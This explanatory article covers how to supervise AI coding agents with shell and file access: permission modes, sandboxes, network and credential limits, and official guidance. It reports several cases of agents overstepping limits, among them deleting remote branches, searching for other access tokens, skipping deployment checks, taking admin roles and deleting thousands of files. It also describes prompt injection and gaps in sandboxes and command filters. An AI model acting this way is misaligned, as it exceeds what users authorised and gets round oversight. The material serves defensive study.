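# Human supervision of AI agents with file and shell access

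## What an agent with file and shell access does, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands, can edit files and run shell commands on a developer's own machine. A shell is a program that runs text commands with the permissions of the account that started it. Most people use these agents to write software, but a shell lets them do nearly anything a person can do at a command line, including changing or deleting a live database. Supervising such an agent means limiting what it can access, checking what it is about to do, and making people responsible for the outcome.

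### One session, step by step

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model this request and a list of the tools it can use. The model can only produce text, so to act on the computer it must write a tool call, which is a request for one action. Here the first tool call is to run `npm test`, which starts the project's tests.

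The harness checks the call against the user's permissions. If they allow it, the harness runs the command and adds the output (three test failures) to the model's input. The model then reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, and the harness checks each of these calls in the same way. This time the tests pass. The model reports this in a short message and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

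In Codex CLI, the model either answers the user or requests a tool call, and the harness appends each result to the prompt and queries the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. Bolin notes that the main product is often the code on the machine rather than the closing message. The files have already changed by the time a user reads "all tests pass", so reading the agent's summaries is a poor substitute for watching its actions.

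The permission check depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness pauses before running `npm test` and prompts the user for approval, unless the user has stored a rule that allows the command. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode is the default in current versions for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, so someone who installs the tool today and changes nothing will see few approval requests.

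When a tool call is refused, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the session continues. The model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Trying another approach is helpful when that approach is safer, but less helpful when it is a way around the refusal.

### Why a shell is different from other tools

Bolin prints part of the tool list that Codex sends to its model. It includes a weather tool, which accepts a latitude and a longitude, and a shell tool, which accepts any command. A supervisor could describe everything the weather tool might do in a sentence or two, which would be impossible for the shell tool.

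Anthropic describes Claude Code's terminal access as "any command you could run", including build tools, package managers and scripts. If the user has logged in to a cloud provider from that terminal, the agent may be able to act on the cloud account too. Many credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) are stored in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values the shell passes to programs it starts. A single permission to use the shell therefore covers every program and credential available to the user's account. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send with the permissions and credentials it holds. With an unrestricted shell, it has roughly the same reach as the person who started it.

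The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. They advise against ever granting broad or unrestricted access.

An agent's reach also affects how much of its work people can undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. It saves no such copy of a remote database or of a deployment that customers are already using.

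### Can, may and meant

Four terms for the controls on an agent are easy to confuse. A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, about what the agent may do and whether it must ask first. An approval prompt is a pause in which a person allows or refuses one tool call. An allow rule is a stored permission that lets matching calls run without a new prompt. A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on the files, network and processes that a command can access.

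An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "don't touch the config files", may well influence the model, but nothing enforces it. In long sessions, the harness also compresses the history into a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

A supervisor can ask three separate questions: what the agent can do, which is determined by its reach and sandbox; what it may do without asking, which is determined by its permissions; and what the user meant, which is not recorded in any setting.

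The agencies' guidance gives an example in which the first two answers are yes and the action is still wrong. An organisation uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad rights to write files. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, although the insider had no authority over the logs.

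*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. The definition doesn't refer to sandboxes or permission rules, so an action that both allow can still be unauthorised. Implicit authorisation is the hard part, since users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it.

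### Four reasons for dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (John Hughes, March 2026) gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker redirects the agent from the user's task to the attacker's by planting instructions in a file, web page or tool output. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

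Hughes illustrates what auto mode should block with five cases adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log.

| Situation | What the agent did | Why Anthropic would block it |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase) | Listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete | The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches |
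| A login error interrupted a task | Searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens | Those tokens could be meant for a different task |
| A user said "cancel my job" on a computing cluster | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The user may have meant another job, and this one could have been someone else's |
| A script needed debugging | Prepared a command to post the script to GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code | The user may consider the script confidential |
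| A deployment command failed its preliminary check | Ran the command again with an option that skips the check | The deployment could affect shared infrastructure |

None of these cases needs an attacker, and most would not look odd in the working day of a human engineer. People who hit a login error do go looking for another key. People do skip a check that they believe is broken. Each action also moves the task forward, which is why Hughes calls overeager behaviour tricky to catch: there is no hostile reasoning to find, only reasonable problem-solving carried past the point that the user authorised. The same delete command would be fine if the user had named those branches and owned them. What is missing in each case is somebody's agreement, and the command itself carries no trace of whether that agreement exists. (The cancelled job could equally count as an honest mistake. The categories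 overlap, and an agent that guesses at a name is both presuming and getting it wrong.)

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three similar later cases inside the company, in which the automated check stopped the agent's action. In the first, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running software containers) and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an agent handling a request for read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

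Qu and colleagues built 500 tasks that look harmless but each contain a trap, and ran them about 7,500 times across four agent products and six models. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products destroyed the credentials.

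The researchers also ran pairs of tasks whose prompts differed only in whether they stated the permitted scope. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. Clear instructions evidently help a good deal, but Qu and colleagues are wary of the zero because they think an agent given the scope stops inferring boundaries and simply matches its actions to the text. The 17.1% doesn't estimate how often Claude Code oversteps in everyday work, because every task contained an opportunity to overstep.

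The choice of harness, the program around the model, affected how often agents overstepped more than the choice of model did. OpenHands, which by default asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness.

The press has also reported honest mistakes by agents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups recovered only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another incident. Junctions are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a command aimed at one folder can act on a different one.

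Prompt injection exploits the step of the loop in which the harness returns output to the model. The user's request and the contents of a downloaded web page end up in the same stream of text, and the model has to identify which parts are instructions from someone entitled to give them. Hughes's example is a file containing an instruction to post the project's secrets to a web address "for validation". An agent that complies will use its ordinary tools and the user's credentials, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine.

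The evidence on misaligned models has shifted during 2026. In March Hughes wrote that Anthropic did not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued the task recklessly and were biased in how they read the evidence that the systems were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced similar results. IT Brief UK reports that no real conversation reached the severity level reserved for scheming, but that the models could be too willing to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal.

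The failure supervisors should expect most often is an agent going too far in trying to complete its task, and not all of this is innocent. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate it is aware that the actions are transgressive.

Newer models do better. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a team that responds by giving the agent ten times as many tasks, or access to production systems, can easily end up with as much damage as before.

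### What supervision has to do

Hughes is right to block the action for all four causes, but the approver needs different information for each. The approver can only recognise overeager behaviour by comparing the action with what the user asked for. Recognising an honest mistake requires facts about the environment, such as who owns a job or which database is live. With an injected or misaligned agent, the approver also has to distrust the agent's explanation of why the action is fine.

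Prevention comes first, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it cannot read. No set of limits will cover every command, so someone or something has to notice when an action goes beyond what the user intended, preferably before it runs. Noticing helps little without a way to stop the agent. In Claude Code, a user can press a key to cancel the running tool call, but this works only if someone is at the keyboard.

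Some damage will get through anyway, so it matters whether anyone can undo it. If an agent can reach the backup, the same command that destroys the original can destroy the backup too. Qu and colleagues mention that in 2026 an agent erased PocketOS's production database along with its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

Finally, a named person has to agree beforehand to answer for what the agent may do. An agent usually acts through the account of the person who started it, so the log on a remote server may show an engineer's name beside a command that the engineer never read. According to the agencies' guidance, records made under a trusted identity look legitimate and can delay detection. Unless someone has accepted responsibility, the log will show which account was used but not who decided that the agent should have it.

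## Matching the level of supervision to the level of access

Before turning on an agent, the person responsible for it has to decide how closely someone will supervise it. An agent with the password to a live database needs much closer supervision than one that can only read documentation, which needs very little. Grading a deployment means writing down what the agent could do with its access, how much harm the worst of those actions would cause, and what supervision the agent therefore needs.

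A task's name is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case when repeating its warning about agents that reach a goal in a way the user never intended. The agent's access turned out to include other people's bookings, which made booking a gym class riskier than most people would have expected.

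### The four factors

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now at version 1.5), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a combination of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, and gives a detailed list of things to check. For an agent with a shell, most of the items on the list fall under four factors. Reach and reversibility mainly affect how bad a failure would be, while autonomy and exposure to untrusted content mainly affect how likely it is.

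IMDA assesses an agent's reach by asking whether it can see personal or confidential data, connect to outside systems, and write as well as read. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. IMDA also contrasts agents that pick from a few predefined tools with agents that can operate any user interface, and an agent with an unrestricted shell belongs in the second group.

**Reversibility** depends on what happens outside the computer as well as on backups. A rescheduled meeting is easy to move back, but nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to undo if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Similarly, the team can replace a leaked key but can't find out for certain who copied the old one.

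**Exposure to untrusted content** means reading anything an outsider could have written, such as web pages, downloaded packages, bug reports or a stranger's code. Stability Solutions, a company featured in IMDA's framework, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. When it built its first agent for the public, it gave that agent a separate, selected dataset and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent saw them. Treating internal and public agents differently is sensible, but it protects the internal agents only while they read nothing an outsider wrote.

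**Autonomy** is the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. IMDA separates it from the agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and describes four degrees of human involvement:

- The agent proposes and the human operates, reviewing and approving every action.
- The agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the human can take over at any time.
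- The agent operates and the human approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database.
- The agent operates and the human observes, perhaps only by auditing the work afterwards.

IMDA applies the scheme to a software engineering agent. With a small action space and little autonomy, the agent can list folders but must ask before it opens a file. With the same action space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write anything or contact external systems. With a large action space and little autonomy, it browses the web and changes files, but either a person approves each step or a fixed procedure dictates it. With a large action space and a lot of autonomy, it browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own.

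A team can reduce risk by limiting either an agent's action-space or its autonomy. Limiting the action-space is usually more reliable because the limit still holds when nobody is paying attention. If an agent has a large action-space and little autonomy, safety depends on whether the person approving its steps catches the harmful ones.

### Why permissions combine

A reviewer who grants permissions one at a time can have a good reason for each and still end up with a dangerous agent. Suppose an agent can read a project's files, one of which contains the password to a customer database. Without network access, the agent can't use the password or send it anywhere. An agent with network access but no private files or credentials might load a malicious web page, but it has nothing worth stealing. An agent with private files, credentials and network access that reaches the database can read the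 password, log in and copy the customers' records to an outside address.

Two of the three are enough for a smaller leak. An agent that can read files and use the network can send out the source code, or the password itself for someone else to use.

Network access also adds risk in both directions, because it can let injected instructions in and data out. IMDA lists access to external systems both as a factor that makes a failure worse and as one that makes it more likely. It recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. A small team can do a rough version on paper by listing what the agent reads that outsiders can write, what private material it reads, and where it can send data. If all three lists have entries, an attacker may be able to extract the private material.

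The Australian Signals Directorate's six-agency guidance describes how this could go wrong in a purchasing department. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only on the first day. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges through it, and can then change contracts and approve payments. A review of the tool alone would have found little risk, so the team has to grade the agent and its tools together, and do so again whenever someone adds a tool or a credential.

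In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends splitting work among several agents with narrow rules rather than using one "all-powerful" agent. This helps less if the agents trust each other completely, because an attacker who controls one can then influence the rest.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, the six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership published guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want a human to approve any action in which an error would have serious consequences, such as a system reset, network egress (sending data out of the network) or the deletion of critical records. They also recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them, which would have stopped the patching agent in their example from clearing the firewall logs.

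The agencies also want system designers or operators, and never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring a human's approval as well.

The advice on network egress would be hard to follow literally, because a programming agent may contact a package server dozens of times in an afternoon, and a person who has to approve every connection will soon stop reading the requests. Approving a short list of destinations once is more realistic. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It asks organisations to choose checkpoints instead, and suggests high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any limits that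 users set for themselves. One of its examples of unusual behaviour is an agent that accesses a system outside the scope of its work, which would cover Anthropic's case of an agent that searched for other access tokens after a login error.

One company example in IMDA's framework is Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, which reads files without approval by default but must ask before it edits files, runs shell commands or makes network requests. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command, so the riskier permission lasts longer. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring for suspicious commands, which can require fresh approval even if the user has already allowed a similar one.

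Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The remaining 10%, including production deployments and changes to security or permissions, are off limits to the agent.

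The Australian Government's AI technical standard for its own agencies now includes criteria for AI agents. Agencies "must" keep a human either in the loop, approving actions, or on the loop, monitoring and able to step in. The suggested measures include human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. For irreversible actions, only approval beforehand is of much use, because a monitor who steps in too late can't undo them.

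The Five Eyes guidance and Singapore's framework are both voluntary. The Australian criteria have the firmest wording, but they address government agencies and place no duty on private companies.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a coding agent

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law, and its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The level of oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely.

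These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval in late June. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of these standards, on quality management, has since appeared.

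An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's classification depends on where people use it, not how it works. They list transparency duties for coding agents, and possibly product-security rules for the code, but do not classify these agents as high-risk. They do classify agents that run IT operations as high-risk if those agents work on critical infrastructure.

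The same coding agent with shell access could fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act at a games studio and within it at a power company. Even at the power company, whether Article 14 applied would depend on the agent's job. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview refers to safety components whose failure could endanger life and health, a description that would probably exclude an agent that patches office laptops.

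The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could lead to more agents being classified as high-risk. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A company that uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk task can also take on the provider's legal duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of that system, so an agent that prepares data for a CV-ranking tool could share the tool's classification.

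The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". For now, a team that uses an agent to write ordinary software has no duty under Article 14 to supervise it, although data protection and security laws may apply.

### Five levels of access

Because the law settles so little, organisations have to set the levels of supervision themselves. The table below is a synthesis, and no agency has published its five levels as a scheme. Where a cell names a source, the item attached to that name is based on published guidance or a company example within it. Everything else, including the whole column of worst outcomes, is a judgement.

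| Access | Worst plausible outcome | Minimum supervision | What would justify moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | The agent reads a password or customer record, which ends up in session logs and with the company hosting the model | Keep secrets out of the folders it can read. Tencent, in IMDA's example, requires no approval for reads | The task needs edits, and version control can restore the files |
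| 2. Edits inside a version-controlled project | The agent deletes work that nobody has committed, or adds a flaw that a reviewer misses | A person reads the changes before merging them. Tencent, in IMDA's example, requires approval to edit in each session | The agent needs to run tests, and the team has tried forbidden actions to check that the limits hold, as IMDA advises |
| 3. Sandboxed shell without network | The agent destroys everything it can write to, or leaves harmful code that a developer later runs outside the sandbox | A person reviews the work before it leaves the sandbox. IMDA suggests a self-contained environment with limited data access | The task needs particular outside addresses, and the agent can read no valuable secrets |
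| 4. Shell with network | Injected instructions make the agent send out source code and any secrets it can read | Limit the destinations. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval of network egress | No person or existing release system can reasonably do the privileged step instead, and the team has practised recovery |
| 5. Shell with credentials for shared or production systems | The agent deletes a live database and its backups, leaks customer data or destroys other teams' work | The Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval before high-impact actions and for credentials issued only when needed. Dayos, in IMDA's example, keeps production deployments from its agent | There is no higher level. The Australian Signals Directorate advises widening access in phases and withdrawing it after failures |

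The grade should reflect the most powerful access the agent holds at any point in the session, even if the task doesn't require it. Some combinations of access don't fit a single row. An agent with read-only access to a production database cannot destroy the data, but if it also has network access, it could leak every record. Anything it sends out therefore needs level five supervision.

The rows are also meant for cases where someone is available and most of the content comes from the team itself. An agent working overnight on a stranger's code needs tighter limits at every level. IMDA advises denying an action by default when the human approver can't be reached.

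A clean record with limited access is not a strong reason to give an agent more. An agent that has spent a month in a sandbox without incident has had no opportunity to delete a production database, so its record provides little evidence about whether it would. The team would get better evidence by giving the agent realistic tasks and fake credentials in a test copy of the next environment and observing what it attempts.

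### One agent, graded twice

The agent in the earlier example, which a user asked to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, belongs at level three, provided that the tests don't need network access. Editing the file alone would fit level two, but the agent also has to run `npm test`. That command starts whatever scripts the project defines, including any the agent has just changed, so it effectively gives the agent a shell. If the tests need a package that is not yet installed, a developer can install it beforehand.

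The worst plausible outcome at this stage is a bad fix. The file handles logins, and the agent could make a failing test pass by weakening the check that the test covers. The change wouldn't affect customers until someone merged and released it, so the team can let the agent work without approving each command. A person should then read the changes, especially to see whether the agent altered the tests as well as the code.

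Now the user types "deploy it". The model, the conversation and the bug are the same, but deployment needs network access and a credential for the production system, which is level five. The user's approval of the fix did not cover the release. A mistake could now lock every customer out or let the wrong people in. The agencies ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself, and such a control should act here.

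The team's simplest option is to keep the agent at level three. An existing release system can hold the credential, and a developer can start the release after reading the changes. If the team wants the agent to deploy, it should issue a short-lived credential for that one service and have a person approve the exact version and destination. Someone should test how to restore the previous version beforehand. The approval should cover only one command, so the agent cannot rerun a failed deployment without its checks, as one of Anthropic's agents did.

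Teams can easily get the first grade wrong. If the developer logged in to the cloud provider that morning and left the credential in the shell, the agent already had level-five access while it was fixing the test.

### Is "low-risk only" realistic?

The agencies' advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks differs sharply from how organisations use them. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the guidance came out as businesses were rushing to add AI tools to their workflows. Stability Solutions has its internal agents resolve network problems around the clock, and Anthropic's agents have had enough access to put other people's training jobs at risk. If a security officer presents "low-risk only" to an engineering department that already uses agents for riskier work,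 the department may ignore the rest of the document too.

One reply is that the agencies meant low-risk tasks as a starting point. They recommend deploying in phases, increasing access and autonomy as operators learn the system's limits, and they attribute their caution to security practices and standards that are still immature. They also discuss at length which high-impact actions a human should approve, which would be odd advice if agents were never supposed to attempt them.

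This reading of the whole document is fair but convenient. The agencies wrote "only", they set no threshold at which the practices would count as mature, and the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the low-risk advice to individuals in August. An organisation whose agents have production credentials today is not following that advice, even if many of its competitors do the same. Common practice shows that the access is useful, but it is weak evidence that the supervision is adequate, because a badly supervised agent can run for months before it makes an expensive mistake.

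A team can often lower the risk of a task without giving up the task, which weakens the objection. Login code matters a great deal to a business, but repairing it in a sandbox with no network and no credentials is low-risk as long as a competent person reviews the result. Many jobs that seem to need level five need it for only one step, which a person or a release system can take instead.

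## Limiting which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach

A decision to keep an agent away from production has to be enforced. Teams use three kinds of control: instructions in the prompt, rules that check the text of a command, and limits that the operating system enforces. Only the operating system's limits hold regardless of what the model tries to do, and they cover less than many users assume.

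### Instructions, command rules and enforced limits

A developer can use the prompt to tell an agent never to read a folder of login keys, but nothing enforces that instruction.

The developer can also add a harness rule that denies access to the folder. According to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. The harness can apply such a rule reliably to its own file-reading tool, because each request names the file. The rule is harder to apply to shell commands, because the harness can check only the command's text, and a program the command starts may open files that the text doesn't mention.

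An operating-system limit applies later, at the moment a program tries to open the file. It blocks the attempt whichever command started the program.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because the harness had dropped it when compressing a long conversation. In 77, a policy covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so the agent could do through the shell what the policy forbade. In 52 (these last three groups overlap), a filter on command text failed because many different commands can delete a file, and even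 one that looks harmless can have many different effects.

These counts don't measure how often each control works, because people post about failures, and a sandbox that blocks a bad command produces no bug report. The posts do show how instructions and text rules fail. A better model would not prevent all of these failures, since no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its input.

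Command rules are still worth having, although they make a poor final safeguard. They take little effort to set up, catch obvious mistakes, and can make distinctions that the operating system doesn't, such as asking before a push to the main branch but not before a push to a test branch.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Both products build their sandboxes from existing operating system features. On macOS, they use Apple's Seatbelt. On Linux, Claude Code uses Bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the computer's files, with some folders read-only or missing. Codex also uses Landlock, which lets a program permanently give up access rights.

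Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains the design of Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can change files in the working directory but not outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy allows connections to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. Anthropic argues that the network limit depends on the file limit, because an agent that could tamper with the system might regain network access.

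Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Sandboxing limits the damage a command can do, so fewer commands need approval. The figure does not directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. It also dates from October 2025, before a second model handled most approvals by default, so a new user today would probably notice a smaller change.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own file tools, MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools) and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set points) all run outside it. Anthropic therefore says that the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs, and describes running it inside a container or virtual machine that encloses the whole agent. The user has to turn the sandbox on. According to Claude Almanac, an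 unofficial guide, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has set Claude Code to stop instead.

Codex runs every shell command in a sandbox, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, describes. Its read-only policy blocks all writing, and its workspace-write policy allows writing in the project. Zhong and colleagues add that when a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex may offer to run it again outside. They compared the defaults of six products:

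| Product | Supplied rules on command text | Shell sandbox | Built-in file tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | User must turn it on | Ask first |
| Codex CLI | 120 | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it | Ask before reading, cannot write |
| OpenCode | 10 | None | Ask first |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | User must turn it on | No access |
| Cursor | None | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it | Full access |
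| VS Code Copilot | 122 | User must turn it on | No access |

Windows users have less protection. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows. Codex has a Windows sandbox based on the system's file access lists. Cursor has no filesystem sandbox on Windows, according to a reply on Cursor's behalf in a forum thread titled *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*.

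### Files

By default, Claude Code's sandbox limits writing much more strictly than reading, so it protects better against destruction than against leaks. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, notes that the sandbox restricts what a command reads only if the user configures it to. The guide *Claude Code Sandboxing* warns that the default policy leaves key files readable and passes on access tokens stored in environment variables. Users can deny or mask both, but only if they know that the default policy exposes them.

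Confining an agent to the project folder also doesn't protect the files inside it. Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% involved harm outside the project, so most would have been possible even if a sandbox had kept the agent inside the folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, often because the user had no backup or had not yet committed the work to version control.

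A team can let the agent write to only part of the project. If a job only concerns the documentation, the source code can be read-only. Better still, the agent can work on a fresh copy of the repository, so that if it deletes everything, the team loses only one session's work.

### Network destinations

A proxy outside the sandbox enforces the list of approved destinations. It stops a command from contacting an attacker's server directly, and it limits where the agent can download code from.

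Restricting an agent to a list of approved sites doesn't make those sites safe. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the requested site but does not inspect encrypted traffic. If the list includes a large code-hosting site, the proxy can't distinguish the company's own repository from a stranger's, and the agent could publish files to the same site it downloads from. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.

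An agent with "read-only" web access can still send information out, because a request for a page can carry data to the server. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

Lists of approved network hosts work best when they are short and specific. For example, a company can run its own copy of a package registry and approve that one address instead of a dozen public ones.

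### Credentials

The remote service enforces the limits on a credential, so they hold even if the sandbox fails. The agent's credential should be separate from the developer's, narrow in what it allows, and short-lived.

If the agent has its own account, the service's log shows which actions came from the agent, and an administrator can cut off its access without locking out the developer. A narrow credential would have stopped the Anthropic agent that took full control of a cloud account to read billing data, because no role with full control would have been available to it. A short-lived credential mainly limits the damage from theft, since a stolen key soon stops working, but it does little against mistakes, many of which take seconds.

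The strongest protection is to keep the credential out of the agent's environment. In the web version of Claude Code, the real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, using a limited credential that works only there. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real credential and forwards the request. Willison's *How we contain Claude across products* quotes Anthropic as saying that credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, an attacker or an inventive model.

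The agent can still misuse whatever the proxy allows. It could push bad code to the permitted branch, or include in a push a secret it had read elsewhere in the project. A proxy that checks only the branch would accept both.

### Processes and the agent's own configuration

Programs that a sandboxed command starts inherit its limits, so an installation script has no more access than the command that launched it. Programs already running outside the sandbox are a weak point, because a sandboxed command may be able to act through one of them with that program's broader permissions. On Linux, Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks one common kind of connection between local programs. Anthropic's setup instructions describe the filter as a separate component that may need installing.

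A local sandbox also does not control processes on other machines. When one of Anthropic's agents tried to kill processes on a shared cluster, its permissions on that cluster determined which ones it could kill.

The agent's configuration needs protection because an agent that can edit its own limits can remove them. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would start the session in the mode that bypasses permissions, or in the mode where a second model approves actions. Without this rule, a downloaded repository could loosen the agent's supervision. An organisation can also impose central settings that override a developer's own.

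Editors, version-control tools and shells load configuration files that can make them run commands later, outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing an editor's security settings, which was possible because the product let them write anywhere in the project. Configuration files like these should be read-only to the agent, even when they are in the project it is editing.

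### The deletion of 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which the developer has since deleted. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

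The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions (links to folders stored elsewhere). The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found.

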